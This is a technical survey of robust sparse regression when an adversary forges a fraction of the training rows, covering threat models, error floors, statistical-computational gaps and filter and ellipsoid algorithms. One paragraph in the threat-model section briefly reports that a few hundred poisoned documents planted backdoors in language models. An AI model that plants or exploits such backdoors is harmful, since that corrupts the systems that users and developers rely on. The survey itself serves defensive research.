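# Sparse regression with adversarially corrupted data: filter and ellipsoid algorithms

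## Sparse regression with forged data

Robust sparse regression estimates a linear model with many inputs, only a few of which matter, from data that an adversary has partly replaced with forgeries. It combines sparse regression, which handles data with more inputs than observations, as is common in genetics and brain imaging, with robust statistics, which has dealt with outliers since the 1960s. Classical robust estimators exist for high-dimensional data, but computing them exactly is intractable when there are many inputs, and the shortcuts known before 2016 lose accuracy as inputs are added. That year, two groups of computer scientists published the first efficient algorithms for estimating a high-dimensional mean with a constant fraction of the points corrupted, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019). Liu,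 Shen and colleagues (2018), in *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, then gave what they believe to be the first algorithm for sparse regression that tolerates a constant fraction of corruption in both the inputs and the responses.

### The linear model with few active inputs

Each row of the training table holds d inputs, written as a vector x, and one response y. The linear model supposes that

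y = xᵀβ* + ξ,

where β* is an unknown vector of d coefficients, xᵀβ* is the sum of the inputs weighted by those coefficients, and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The task is to estimate β* from n rows. Ordinary least squares picks the β that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, the gaps y − xᵀβ between response and prediction. It works well when n is much larger than d. When d exceeds n, there are fewer equations than unknowns, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the table perfectly. This is an everyday situation: the cancer data that Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) analysed in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* have 59 observations and 22,283 candidate inputs.

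Sparsity makes the problem solvable. Call β* k-sparse if at most k of its coordinates differ from zero. Without noise, if two different k-sparse vectors both fit the table, their difference has at most 2k non-zero coordinates and gives zero on every row. With randomly drawn inputs and at least 2k rows this does not happen, so the k-sparse solution is unique. Noise requires only moderately more data, and for random inputs a number of clean rows proportional to k log d is enough. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) call it a central lesson of their field that dimension is rarely the real obstacle if the problem has structure such as sparsity.

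There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 inputs from 10,000, so trying every set of k inputs is infeasible, and practitioners usually use the lasso instead. It minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty of nλ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, where the user sets λ. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and a computer can find the minimum quickly.

The running example has d = 10,000 inputs, k = 10 non-zero coefficients, noise σ = 1 and a forged fraction ε = 0.05. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and all ten non-zero coefficients equal 1 where a calculation needs their values. Theorems in this field hold only up to constant factors, so the numbers calculated from them for this example omit those constants and any logarithm of 1/ε, and are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Here, k log d is about 92 clean rows.

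### What the adversary may do

Researchers study forged rows mainly because of data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm. NIST distinguishes attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from targeted and backdoor attacks, which spoil its output only in chosen cases. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned four linear regression methods, including the lasso, on health, loan and property data, keeping every forged value within the range of the genuine data. In their medical case study, the attack changed the predicted dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 75% of patients, by 93% on average.

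A small number of forgeries can also compromise a model trained on a very large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This result helps motivate the study of sparse regression with forged data, but it doesn't bear on the error bounds, because a backdoor in a language model differs from a shifted regression coefficient.

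The standard threat model is ε-corruption, also called strong contamination. An adversary inspects a sample of n clean rows and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary rows. The analyst receives the resulting table without being told which rows were replaced. With 2,000 rows and ε = 0.05, the adversary can replace up to 100. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, and point out that it assumes nothing about the corrupted rows except how many there are.

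The older Huber contamination model gives the adversary less power. Each row comes with probability ε from an outlier distribution that the adversary chose without seeing the sample, so the clean rows are still a fair sample of the true distribution. Under ε-corruption, the clean rows may be biased because the adversary can also delete rows. For example, if the adversary deletes the 100 rows in which some input best agrees with the response, that input's effect will look smaller in the rows that remain.

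Sparse regression is fairly easy when the adversary can change only the responses. The usual remedy is the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small residuals but only linearly for large ones, limiting the influence of any single response. Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, use it to build an estimator that tolerates arbitrary outliers in the responses without knowing their number, the noise level or the sparsity. This protection fails when the adversary can also change the inputs, as it always can under ε-corruption, which replaces whole rows. In *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit*, Shin and Park (2026) give a finite-sample guarantee for replaced responses with clean inputs, and treat the replacement of whole rows as a separate quantity.

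### What one forged row does

An example with two inputs shows the damage one forged row can do. Suppose there are 100 clean rows in which each of the four combinations (x₁, x₂) = (±1, ±1) appears 25 times, and y = 2x₁ without noise, so the true coefficients are (2, 0). Adding one forged row gives n = 101, and we set λ = 0.2. The last column replaces the squared residuals in the lasso with absolute ones, a common way to seek robustness.

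| Forged row | Least squares | Lasso | Lasso with absolute residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | (1.90, 0) | (2, 0) |
| x = (0, 10), y = 100 | (2, 5) | (1.90, 4.95) | (2, 0) |
| x = (0, 200), y = 2,000 | (2, 9.98) | (1.90, 9.97) | (0, 10) |

In least squares, the second coefficient equals the sum of x₂y divided by the sum of x₂². The clean rows contribute 0 and 100 to these sums, and the forged row (0, 10) with y = 100 contributes 1,000 and 100, which gives 1,000/200 = 5. The lasso penalty lowers this estimate only slightly. Minimizing absolute residuals instead resists the smaller forgery, but with the larger one it drops the true input and keeps only the false one.

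Checking the residuals after fitting does not help identify the forged row. In the last row of the table, the least-squares fit misses the forged response by about 5 and every clean response by about 10. The forged row has pulled the fit so close to itself that a rule that deletes the worst-fitting rows would start with the clean ones.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Alfons and colleagues proved that the lasso has a breakdown point of 1/n, whether it uses squared or absolute residuals. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of rows whose replacement can send the estimate to infinity, so replacing a single row is enough. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, proved that a forged row can also make nearly any method that minimises a convex loss of the residuals under a convex limit on the coefficients select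 the wrong inputs. The adversary copies the values of β* onto a decoy set of inputs and writes a row that these decoy coefficients fit exactly, with zeros on the true inputs and huge values on the decoys. Every candidate that uses the right inputs then misfits the forged row by as much as the adversary likes, so the method selects a wrong set.

### Forged rows of ordinary length

The row (0, 200) is easy to detect because every clean row in that table has length √2, so a rule that discards long rows catches it. In high dimension the same rule catches much less. The length of a vector of d independent standard normal inputs is close to √d, which in the running example is 100, give or take 0.7. Forged rows can therefore have length 100 without standing out, and they can all point in the same direction. Diakonikolas and Kane calculate that a fraction ε of such points shifts an average by about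 ε√d. Here that is 5 units, along a direction in which clean points have a standard deviation of 1.

A row with a single entry of 100 is still conspicuous, but a more careful adversary can hide the individual entries too. Suppose the adversary picks ten decoy inputs whose true coefficient is zero. In half of the forged rows, the ten true inputs are −2, the ten decoys are +2, the remaining 9,980 inputs are fresh normal draws, and the response is 6.3. The other half use the same values with the signs reversed, which keeps the averages at zero. The entries, length and response of a forged row all look ordinary. A clean row has about 455 entries beyond ±2, the forged row's length is about 100.3, and clean responses have a standard deviation of 3.3, so 6.3 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

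Least squares nevertheless gives badly wrong estimates, even with so many rows that sampling error is negligible. With 5% of rows forged in this way, it assigns a coefficient of 0.47 to each true input, which should get 1, and 0.53 to each decoy, which should get 0. Keeping the ten largest coefficients would therefore select exactly the ten decoys. The Euclidean distance between the estimate and β* is 2.4, while β* itself has length 3.2.

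Chen and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 4,000 inputs, 1,600 clean rows and ten non-zero coefficients. They tested the lasso and a convex method equivalent to the Huber loss with a lasso penalty. They also tried the second method after rescaling the largest entries of the table, and after discarding the rows that held the most of them. Neither step helped much. Beyond about 4% forged rows, all of these methods returned estimates close to zero.

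The forged rows can be detected because they share a pattern that raises the variance in some direction. For a vector v of length 1, the variance along v is the variance of the numbers vᵀx over the rows x. In the running example, the clean rows have variance 1 along every such v. Suppose v puts weights of equal size on the twenty inputs that the careful adversary used, with negative weights on the true inputs and positive weights on the others. The forged rows then have vᵀx of about +8.9 or −8.9, and the variance of the full data along v rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 4.95.

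This holds in general, because moving an average by δ along some direction requires a fraction ε of the points to lie about δ/ε out along it, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. The shift of 5 units above would add 500. Outliers scattered in random directions add no such excess anywhere, but they also largely cancel out in the average, so an algorithm can leave them in. The hard part is finding the direction of the shift. With 2,000 clean rows and 10,000 inputs, some direction shows a variance of about 10 by chance alone, which would hide the 4.95. The search must therefore be limited to sparse directions, and there are far too many sets of twenty inputs to try one by one.

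### The goal

The goal is to find an estimate β̂ of β* with a bound on the Euclidean distance ‖β̂ − β*‖ that depends on ε and σ but does not grow with d. When the inputs are independent with variance 1, this distance also determines the expected squared prediction error on a fresh clean row, which is ‖β̂ − β*‖² + σ². Even with unlimited data, the distance cannot shrink to zero, because some forgeries are indistinguishable from clean data.

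A high breakdown point is a much weaker guarantee. Alfons and colleagues proposed sparse least trimmed squares, which fits the lasso to whichever h rows give the smallest penalised loss. When h is three quarters of n, its breakdown point is about 25%, regardless of d. This prevents the estimate from becoming arbitrarily large, but would still allow an error of 2.4 in the running example.

An estimate can be close to the true coefficients without identifying exactly which ones are non-zero. Chen and colleagues studied a brute-force search over all subsets of rows and all sets of k inputs. They showed that, in a setting with noise variance k, an adversary can make even this search return the wrong inputs by forging about 3n/(k + 1) rows.

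### Gradients, thresholds and convex sets

Gradient descent finds a minimum by taking repeated small steps downhill. For one row, half the squared residual has the gradient g = x(xᵀβ − y), a vector of d numbers that points in the direction of steepest increase and is called the row's gradient sample. The algorithm starts from β = 0, averages the gradient samples over the table, moves β a step against that average, and repeats. Over clean data the average is close to the population gradient Σ(β − β*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the running example Σ is the identity, so the average is close to β − β* and each step moves β almost directly toward β*. A forged row affects each step only through its one vector in the average, so robust regression reduces to a series of mean estimation problems.

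Hard thresholding keeps the largest coordinates of a vector in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two coordinates, (3, −0.2, 0.5, −4) becomes (3, 0, 0, −4). Iterative hard thresholding applies this operation after every gradient step to keep the estimate sparse.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. This matters because there are efficient general methods for finding a point in a convex set. The possible row deletions do not form a convex set, because the point halfway between "delete row 3" and "delete row 7" is not itself the deletion of one row. We get a convex set by instead giving each row a non-negative weight, where the weights sum to 1 and each is at most 1/((1 − ε)n). The halfway point is then in the set, with rows 3 and 7 each at half the maximum weight.

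Both options lead to working algorithms, one using the ellipsoid method, a general procedure for finding a point in a convex set, to search for good weights, and the other using a filter to delete suspicious rows in rounds. In *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2019) designed their filter to replace the ellipsoid method, which runs in polynomial time but which they considered too slow to be practical.

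### The procedure in outline

The analyst first uses d, k, ε and σ to predict the attainable error and the number of rows needed to reach it. Starting from β = 0, they then take gradient steps with hard thresholding, replacing the plain average of the gradient samples with an estimate that forged rows cannot move far. At each step, the analyst checks whether the gradient samples vary too much along any sparse direction, and accepts the current average if they do not. If the check finds such a direction, the analyst uses that direction to reweight the samples (the ellipsoid method) or delete some of them (the filter), then checks again. Before relying on the result, the analyst tunes the quantities that are not given in practice, such as k, ε and the step size, using data that may themselves contain forgeries. Finally, they test the estimator against forged rows designed with knowledge of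 the defence.

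## How much accuracy and how much data to expect

The analyst first has to decide which part of the data an adversary might forge, because that largely determines how many rows the estimate needs. On clean data, the lasso's error is about σ√(k log d / n), so an error of 0.05 in the running example requires k log d / 0.05², or about 36,800 rows. Fast methods need about as many if the adversary can change only the responses, but if the adversary can replace whole rows, the fast methods that provably reach the same accuracy need about ten times as many.

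### Forged responses, genuine inputs

This model suits data where the analyst measures the inputs directly but gets the responses from others, such as labels supplied by volunteers. The standard estimator minimises the Huber loss plus the lasso penalty. For a residual r and a threshold τ, the Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| ≤ τ and τ|r| − τ²/2 otherwise. Using this loss clips the residual in each gradient sample x(xᵀβ − y) to between −τ and τ, so a forged response of a million moves the gradient no further than one whose residual is just past τ.

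The same estimator can be written as a lasso with an extra unknown θ for each row, which corrects that row's residual r. For each row, the minimum of (r − θ)²/2 + τ|θ| over θ equals the Huber loss of r. The best θ is zero when |r| ≤ τ and otherwise r shrunk towards zero by τ. Huber regression therefore estimates the forgeries as a second sparse vector alongside β.

The adversary can still choose which rows to spoil. To push the estimate along a direction v, the most effective rows are those with the largest |vᵀx|. For normal inputs, the top fraction ε of rows has |vᵀx| of about √(2 log(1/ε)), so the clipped push is of order ε√log(1/ε). A term of this size appears in the error bound of Sasai and Fujisawa, which for a fraction ε of forged responses is, up to a constant and a small term for the failure probability,

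ς(√(k log(ed/k) / n) + ε√log(1/ε)),

where ς is the mean absolute value of the noise. In the running example, the second term is about 0.05 without the logarithm and 0.09 with it. The first term is larger until n reaches tens of thousands. With 2,000 rows, sampling error alone is about 0.21, and 100 forged responses add little to it.

The right threshold and penalty both scale with the noise, whose size the analyst doesn't know in practice. Sasai and Fujisawa start from a deliberate overestimate of ς, then alternate between fitting β with the current value and re-estimating ς from the residuals. To re-estimate ς, they split the residuals into blocks, average the absolute values within each block and take the median of the averages, which a few corrupted blocks can't move far. *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (2022) instead modifies the loss so that the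 tuning no longer depends on the noise level. Its corruption term is ε log(1/ε) for light-tailed noise, or 0.15 here, so the iterative method has the better bound.

It might seem that genuine inputs should allow an error below σε, and in one version of the problem they do. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study regression on p inputs without sparsity, where each response comes with probability ε from an arbitrary distribution that may depend on that row's inputs. They prove that the best possible error is of order

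σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)),

which goes to zero as n/p grows, even for a fixed ε. With a single input the idea is simple. A forged response does less damage to the slope when x is large, so the analyst keeps only the rows with |x| above a cutoff and minimises the sum of absolute residuals on those. With many inputs all rows have nearly the same length, and the estimator instead has to select rows separately for every direction. That requires a search which is infeasible for large p. The result also shows that an earlier published lower bound, by which genuine inputs gave no advantage here, has a faulty proof.

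The improvement is small in any case. Ignoring constants, halving the corruption term requires nε²/p of about 52, which for p = 10 and ε = 0.05 means 208,000 rows. Cutting it to a tenth would require nε²/p of about e¹⁰⁰. Fast algorithms probably can't achieve even that much. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that any statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through approximate averages, needs a number of samples that grows as p to a power proportional to (ε/δ)² to reach error σδ with a feasible number of queries. Within that query limit, such an algorithm can't beat σε by more than a constant factor with any polynomial number of samples, and minimising absolute residuals by linear programming already achieves σ(√(p/n) + ε). The improvement also disappears if the adversary picks which responses to replace after seeing the whole sample, as under ε-corruption. So σε is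 the sensible target for forged responses.

Much better results are possible only against an oblivious adversary, one whose changes to the responses are independent of the inputs. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers responses that are exactly xᵀβ* for a fraction α of rows and carry arbitrary added errors in the rest. About d/α rows determine β* exactly, even when most responses are wrong, but the known fast algorithms use about d/α², which for α = 0.1 means 100d rows instead of 10d. The paper proves that fast statistical query algorithms need at least about √d/α² rows and conjectures that they need about d/α². Independence from the inputs is a reasonable assumption for faulty sensors but not for an attacker who has seen the data.

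### The error floor for forged rows

Clipping the residual no longer bounds a row's effect once the adversary controls the inputs too. Some error remains even with unlimited data, and a calculation shows how much. Take two versions of the running example that differ only in the first coefficient, which is 1 in one and 1.165 in the other. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. For the distributions of (x, y) under the two versions, it is about 0.165/π = 0.053, which equals ε/(1 − ε) for ε = 0.05.

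The two versions are just close enough for the forged rows to hide the difference. When the first version is true, the adversary draws forged rows from the region where the second is more likely, and when the second is true, from the region where the first is more likely. The resulting tables have the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them, and every estimator is off by at least 0.083 in one of the two cases. The forged rows need not depend on the sample, so this lower bound holds even under Huber contamination.

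Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that this floor and the ordinary sampling error are the only obstacles. Under Huber contamination, the best achievable error is, up to a constant,

σ · max(√(k log d / n), ε),

with log(ed/k) in place of log d in the exact statement. The estimator that reaches it maximises regression depth. For a candidate β and a direction u, count the fraction of rows in which uᵀx and the residual y − xᵀβ have the same sign. At the true coefficients and on clean rows the residual is pure noise, so the fraction is one half in every direction. For a wrong β, choose u = β − β*. The residual is then ξ − uᵀx, which leans against uᵀx, and the fraction drops to 1/2 − arctan(‖u‖/σ)/π. The depth of β is the smallest such fraction over all 2k-sparse directions u, and the estimator picks the k-sparse β with the greatest depth.

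Depth is robust because each row counts once, however extreme it is. A proportion ε of forged rows can change any fraction by at most about ε, so a candidate whose clean depth is far below one half can't have the greatest depth. In the running example with unlimited data, this argument bounds the error by tan(πε/(1 − ε)), or 0.167. Since the floor is 0.083, the best achievable error is between 1.7 and 3.3 times the 0.05 predicted by the max formula, which omits constants.

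The two terms in Gao's rate are equal when n = k log d / ε², the 36,800 rows from before. With fewer rows, forgery doesn't change the rate. By Gao's result, an adversary can forge about √(n k log d) rows without changing it. For n = 2,000 that is roughly 430 rows, well above the 100 allowed in the running example. Beyond 36,800 rows, more data barely improves the rate.

Nobody knows how to compute this estimator for large problems. The count changes in jumps as β varies, so it has no useful gradient, and both the outer search over k-sparse candidates and the inner search over 2k-sparse directions involve too many supports to enumerate. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019) describes optimising regression depth as a hard computational problem, and the 2026 work on forged responses calls it intractable.

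### What fast algorithms need

For fast algorithms, the sample size grows with k² instead of k. The ellipsoid algorithm of Liu, Shen and colleagues reaches an error of order σε, up to logarithms, from about k² log d / ε² rows when the inputs are independent with variance 1. In the running example that is 368,000 rows. Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, prove a larger error, of order σ√ε, from only k² log d / ε rows, which in the example is an error of 0.22 from 18,400 rows. They first discard or down-weight rows whose inputs look corrupted, then fit the rest by minimising the Huber loss with a lasso penalty, as if only the responses could still be wrong.

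| What the adversary forges | Method | Rows | Error | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | lasso | 36,800 | 0.05 | yes |
| responses | Huber loss with lasso penalty | 36,800 | 0.05 | yes |
| whole rows | regression depth | 36,800 | 0.05 | no |
| whole rows | ellipsoid algorithm | 368,000 | 0.05 | yes |
| whole rows | Liu and Novikov's method | 18,400 | 0.22 | yes |

The last row of the table is pessimistic for the running example because Liu and Novikov's count of 18,400 rows allows for heavy-tailed inputs. For light-tailed inputs, including normal ones, they need only k² times some power of log d, plus k log d / ε. They don't state the power. A power of one gives about 2,800 rows and a power of two gives about 10,300, but the true requirement could be higher.

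When k is small, about k log d rows can be enough. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, note that two known algorithms, one of them from Chen and colleagues, work with that many rows if ε is below roughly 1/√k, but with an error of about ε√k. At ε = 0.05, that error is 0.16 for k = 10 before logarithms, which is smaller than the 0.22 in the table, but 0.5 for k = 100. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) similarly trades accuracy for speed. It estimates a sparse mean from corrupted data with a near-optimal sample size and an error of about k^(1/(4L)) ε, where L controls the trade-off with running time. The paper does not cover sparse regression, but predicts similar speed-ups there.

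Among whole-row models, the choice between ε-corruption and Huber contamination matters less. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) studies estimating the mean of a normal distribution without sparsity. It shows that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm achieves error below ε√log(1/ε) under ε-corruption, while a fast algorithm achieves error of order ε under Huber contamination. The error is larger under ε-corruption because the adversary can delete rows, which lets it hide a slightly larger shift in the mean. The extra factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

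### Why k² may be unavoidable

The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses the term "statistical-computational gap" for situations like this one, where exhaustive search succeeds with few samples but every known fast algorithm needs more. One slow algorithm is enough to show that the task is possible with few samples, but showing that it is hard would require ruling out all fast algorithms. No one currently knows how to prove this, though there are two kinds of partial evidence for it.

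Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give the first kind, for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of a row and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance. It has no access to individual rows. Answering a query with tolerance t from real data takes about 1/t² samples, so a finer tolerance requires more data. Gradient descent, spectral methods and most other standard techniques fit this form.

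Their hard example is a normal distribution whose unknown mean v is k-sparse and has length 1. In every direction perpendicular to v, the data are standard normal. Along v, the clean points centre on 1, and the forged points are placed so that the overall mean is zero. With ε = 0.05, this puts the forged points at −19, since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. Averages of single inputs then carry no information about v. Products of two inputs still carry some, but the amount in each pair of relevant inputs is only proportional to 1/k.

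The lower bound then follows from counting. There are a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions v, and the corresponding data distributions are nearly uncorrelated, so one query of limited tolerance can rule out only a few directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that estimates the mean to within 1/2 needs either a tolerance of about 1/k, and hence nearly k² samples, or a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial. The bound also holds under Huber contamination.

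Liu and Novikov extend the result to regression. Among rows with the same response y, normal inputs with variance 1 have mean yβ*/(σ² + ‖β*‖²). This mean is a k-sparse multiple of β*, so an algorithm that estimates β* also estimates a sparse mean. They prove that with at most k^1.99 samples, any statistical query algorithm that reaches an error of 0.00001 needs superpolynomially many queries, provided that k ≤ √d and ε is at least of order 1/√log d. The result is asymptotic in d, because an error that small is attainable only if ε is about that small too, and the condition on ε then requires log d to be around 10¹⁰.

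These bounds need no unproved assumption, but they cover only efficient statistical query algorithms. Slow statistical query algorithms succeed with about k log d samples. Fast algorithms outside this class can also solve some problems that efficient statistical query algorithms can't, as when Gaussian elimination learns parity functions from noiseless data.

Brennan and Bresler's evidence applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, but it depends on an assumption related to the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of N vertices is joined, and then K secretly chosen vertices are all joined to one another to form a clique. The task is to find the clique, or just to detect that it exists. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when K is much smaller than √N. Brennan and Bresler assume a somewhat stronger version,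 for graphs with two sides, in which the solver is also told how one side is divided into groups and that each group contains exactly one member of the clique. This extra information seems to help the solver little.

The reduction from that assumption is a fast procedure that converts a graph with a hidden clique into a regression table in which an ε-fraction of the rows is corrupt. A fast algorithm that solved the regression problem with too few rows would therefore also detect hidden cliques. The corrupt rows have to arise from the clique, because if the procedure made them up itself, it could also identify them, and the remaining problem would be ordinary sparse regression, which is easy.

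The prediction is that a polynomial-time algorithm needs about k²ε²/t⁴ rows, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate β* to within error t, which is k²/ε² rows when t = ε. The proof requires k to be much smaller than n^(1/6), which Brennan and Bresler consider an artefact of their technique. This requirement confines ε to the range between about n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3). At 36,800 rows, taken literally, that means ε between 0.5% and 3% and k below about 6, so the theorem does not cover the running example. Their companion theorem for sparse means does cover constant ε.

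No one has refuted the assumption so far. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques much smaller than √N, despite decades of effort, and lists four families of algorithms that provably fail on them. A proof of the assumption is a long way off, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. A single fast algorithm could still refute it. Brennan and Bresler's theorem would then rest on a false assumption, but the statistical query bounds would still hold. For regression without sparsity, Adil and colleagues prove further gaps of this type when the covariance of the inputs is unknown.

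For the running example, the evidence that fast algorithms need more data is weaker than the tenfold difference in the table suggests. The predicted barrier, k²/ε², is 40,000 rows, only slightly more than the 36,800 that regression depth needs. The algorithms' 368,000 rows exceed the barrier by a factor of log d, which is 9.2, and the lower bounds ignore factors of that kind. A fast algorithm that reached the floor with 50,000 rows would therefore not contradict them. The gap between regression depth and the barrier widens as k grows. With k = 100, regression depth needs 368,000 rows, the barrier is 4 million, and the ellipsoid algorithm's guarantee requires 37 million.

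## Gradient steps with hard thresholding

The ellipsoid algorithm that reaches an error of order σε is iterative hard thresholding with a robust gradient estimate in place of the plain average. Liu and colleagues prove that any sufficiently accurate gradient estimate suffices, so the loop and the estimate can be analysed separately. Most of the difficulty is in the estimate, and the analysis of the loop is short enough to give in full here.

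### The loop line by line

The analyst supplies the table, the number k' of coordinates to keep (at least k), the number of rounds T, and a routine that estimates gradients robustly.

1. Start from β = 0.
2. For every row, compute the gradient sample g = x(xᵀβ − y) at the current β.
3. Pass the gradient samples to the robust routine, which returns an estimate Ĝ of the population gradient G.
4. Compute z = β − ηĜ, where the step size η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ.
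5. Keep the k' coordinates of z that are largest in absolute value, set the others to zero, and call the result β.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T rounds are complete, then return β.

The proof uses a fresh batch of rows in each round, but the experiments reuse the whole table. Apart from step 3, each round takes little compute, about 20 million multiplications with 2,000 rows and 10,000 inputs.

If step 3 uses the plain average, the careful adversary's rows, with inputs of ±2 and responses of ±6.3, can make the algorithm select the decoys. At β = 0 the gradient sample is −yx, so each forged row contributes 12.6 on every true input and −12.6 on every decoy. Clean rows average −1 on the true inputs and 0 on the decoys. With 5% of rows forged and plenty of data, the plain average is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 12.6 = −0.32 on each true input and −0.63 on each decoy. The step size is 1, so z is 0.32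 on the true inputs and 0.63 on the decoys, and step 5 keeps exactly the ten decoys.

### Why the gradient is sparse

On a clean row, the gradient sample equals xxᵀ(β − β*) − xξ. The noise term has mean zero, so the population gradient is G = Σ(β − β*). When Σ is the identity, G = β − β*, which has at most k' + k non-zero coordinates because step 5 leaves β with at most k' and β* has at most k. In the running example, with k' = k = 10, that is at most 20 of the 10,000 coordinates.

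This makes it possible to estimate the gradient from fewer rows than inputs. Near β*, each coordinate of an average over 2,000 clean gradient samples has a standard deviation of 1/√2000, or 0.022. The error vector therefore has length 2.2 over all 10,000 coordinates, but only 0.1 over 20. A routine that keeps only the largest coordinates of its estimate has an error close to 0.1, though larger by a logarithmic factor because the 20 coordinates to keep aren't known in advance.

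With Σ = I and an exact gradient, the loop would finish in one round, because z = β − (β − β*) = β*. It needs more rounds only because Ĝ has an error, which shrinks as β approaches β*. When Σ is not the identity, G is usually dense even if β − β* is sparse, so estimating G from few rows requires extra assumptions about Σ.

### Why the errors do not accumulate

Liu and colleagues call a routine a robust sparse gradient estimator if, with high probability,

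‖Ĝ − G‖² ≤ α‖G‖² + ψ.

The first term is an error relative to the size of the gradient, so it vanishes as β approaches β*, while the second remains even at β*. Leaving out logarithms, α is about ε² and ψ about ε²σ² for the ellipsoid method, while α is about ε and ψ about εσ² for the filter. The theorem is that the loop then ends with an error of order √ψ, the same order as the error of a single gradient estimate near β*.

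Step 5 is the delicate part of the proof, because thresholding can move a vector away from β*. For example, when d = 2, k = k' = 1, z = (1, 1) and β* = (0, 1.618), the two coordinates of z are tied. If thresholding keeps the first, it returns (1, 0), and the distance to β* rises from 1.18 to 1.90, a factor of 1.618.

This example is the worst possible one. Shen and Li (2016), in *A Tight Bound of Hard Thresholding*, proved that for any vector z and any k-sparse β*, keeping k' ≥ k coordinates multiplies the distance to β* by at most

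√ζ = (√r + √(4 + r))/2, where r = k/k',

as long as k + k' is at most d. (Their formula for ζ looks different but is equivalent.) When k' = k this is 1.618, and it falls towards 1 as k' grows. The idea of the proof is that thresholding does harm only when it keeps a false coordinate and drops a true one. It always keeps the larger values, so the dropped values have a total squared size of at most r times that of the false ones. The rest is a one-variable maximisation over how far the dropped values of z can lie from those of β*. Before this result, the usual bound was 2, from the triangle inequality.

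The convergence proof now takes a few lines. Write Δ = β − β* for the error before a round. Since G = ΣΔ,

z − β* = (I − ηΣ)Δ + η(G − Ĝ).

Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. With η equal to 1 over the largest eigenvalue, the eigenvalues of ηΣ lie between 1/κ and 1, so the first term has length at most (1 − 1/κ)‖Δ‖. By the definition of the estimator, the second has length at most √α‖Δ‖ + η√ψ. Thresholding multiplies the total by at most √ζ, so

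new error ≤ q × old error + √ζ η√ψ, with q = √ζ(1 − 1/κ + √α).

If q < 1, each round multiplies the bound on the error by q and then adds √ζ η√ψ. After T rounds, the error is therefore at most q^T‖β*‖ + √ζ η√ψ/(1 − q). The first term falls below √ψ after a number of rounds proportional to log(‖β*‖/√ψ), and the second is the claimed multiple of √ψ.

In the running example, κ = 1. The proof allows √α up to 1/(2κ), which is 0.5 here, so q = 1.618 × 0.5 = 0.809. The old factor of 2 would have given q = 1, and the proof would not have shown that the error shrinks. The table shows how the bound changes from the starting error ‖β*‖ = 3.16, with √ψ = σε = 0.05. Its last column uses √α = ε = 0.05, the value for the ellipsoid method if we ignore constants and logarithms.

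| Round | Error bound, √α = 0.5 | Error bound, √α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.088 |

With the largest α that the proof allows, the bound levels off at 0.42, more than eight times √ψ, and nearly reaches that value after 20 rounds. With the smaller α, it levels off at less than twice √ψ, and three rounds are enough to get close.

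### How many coordinates to keep

When κ = 1, the loop can keep k' = k coordinates. When the inputs are correlated, κ exceeds 1 and each gradient step makes less progress, so the same expansion from thresholding could cancel that progress. Keeping more coordinates reduces the expansion by bringing √ζ closer to 1. Liu and colleagues set k' = κ²k, require √α ≤ 1/(2κ), and state that q is then at most 1 − 1/(10κ).

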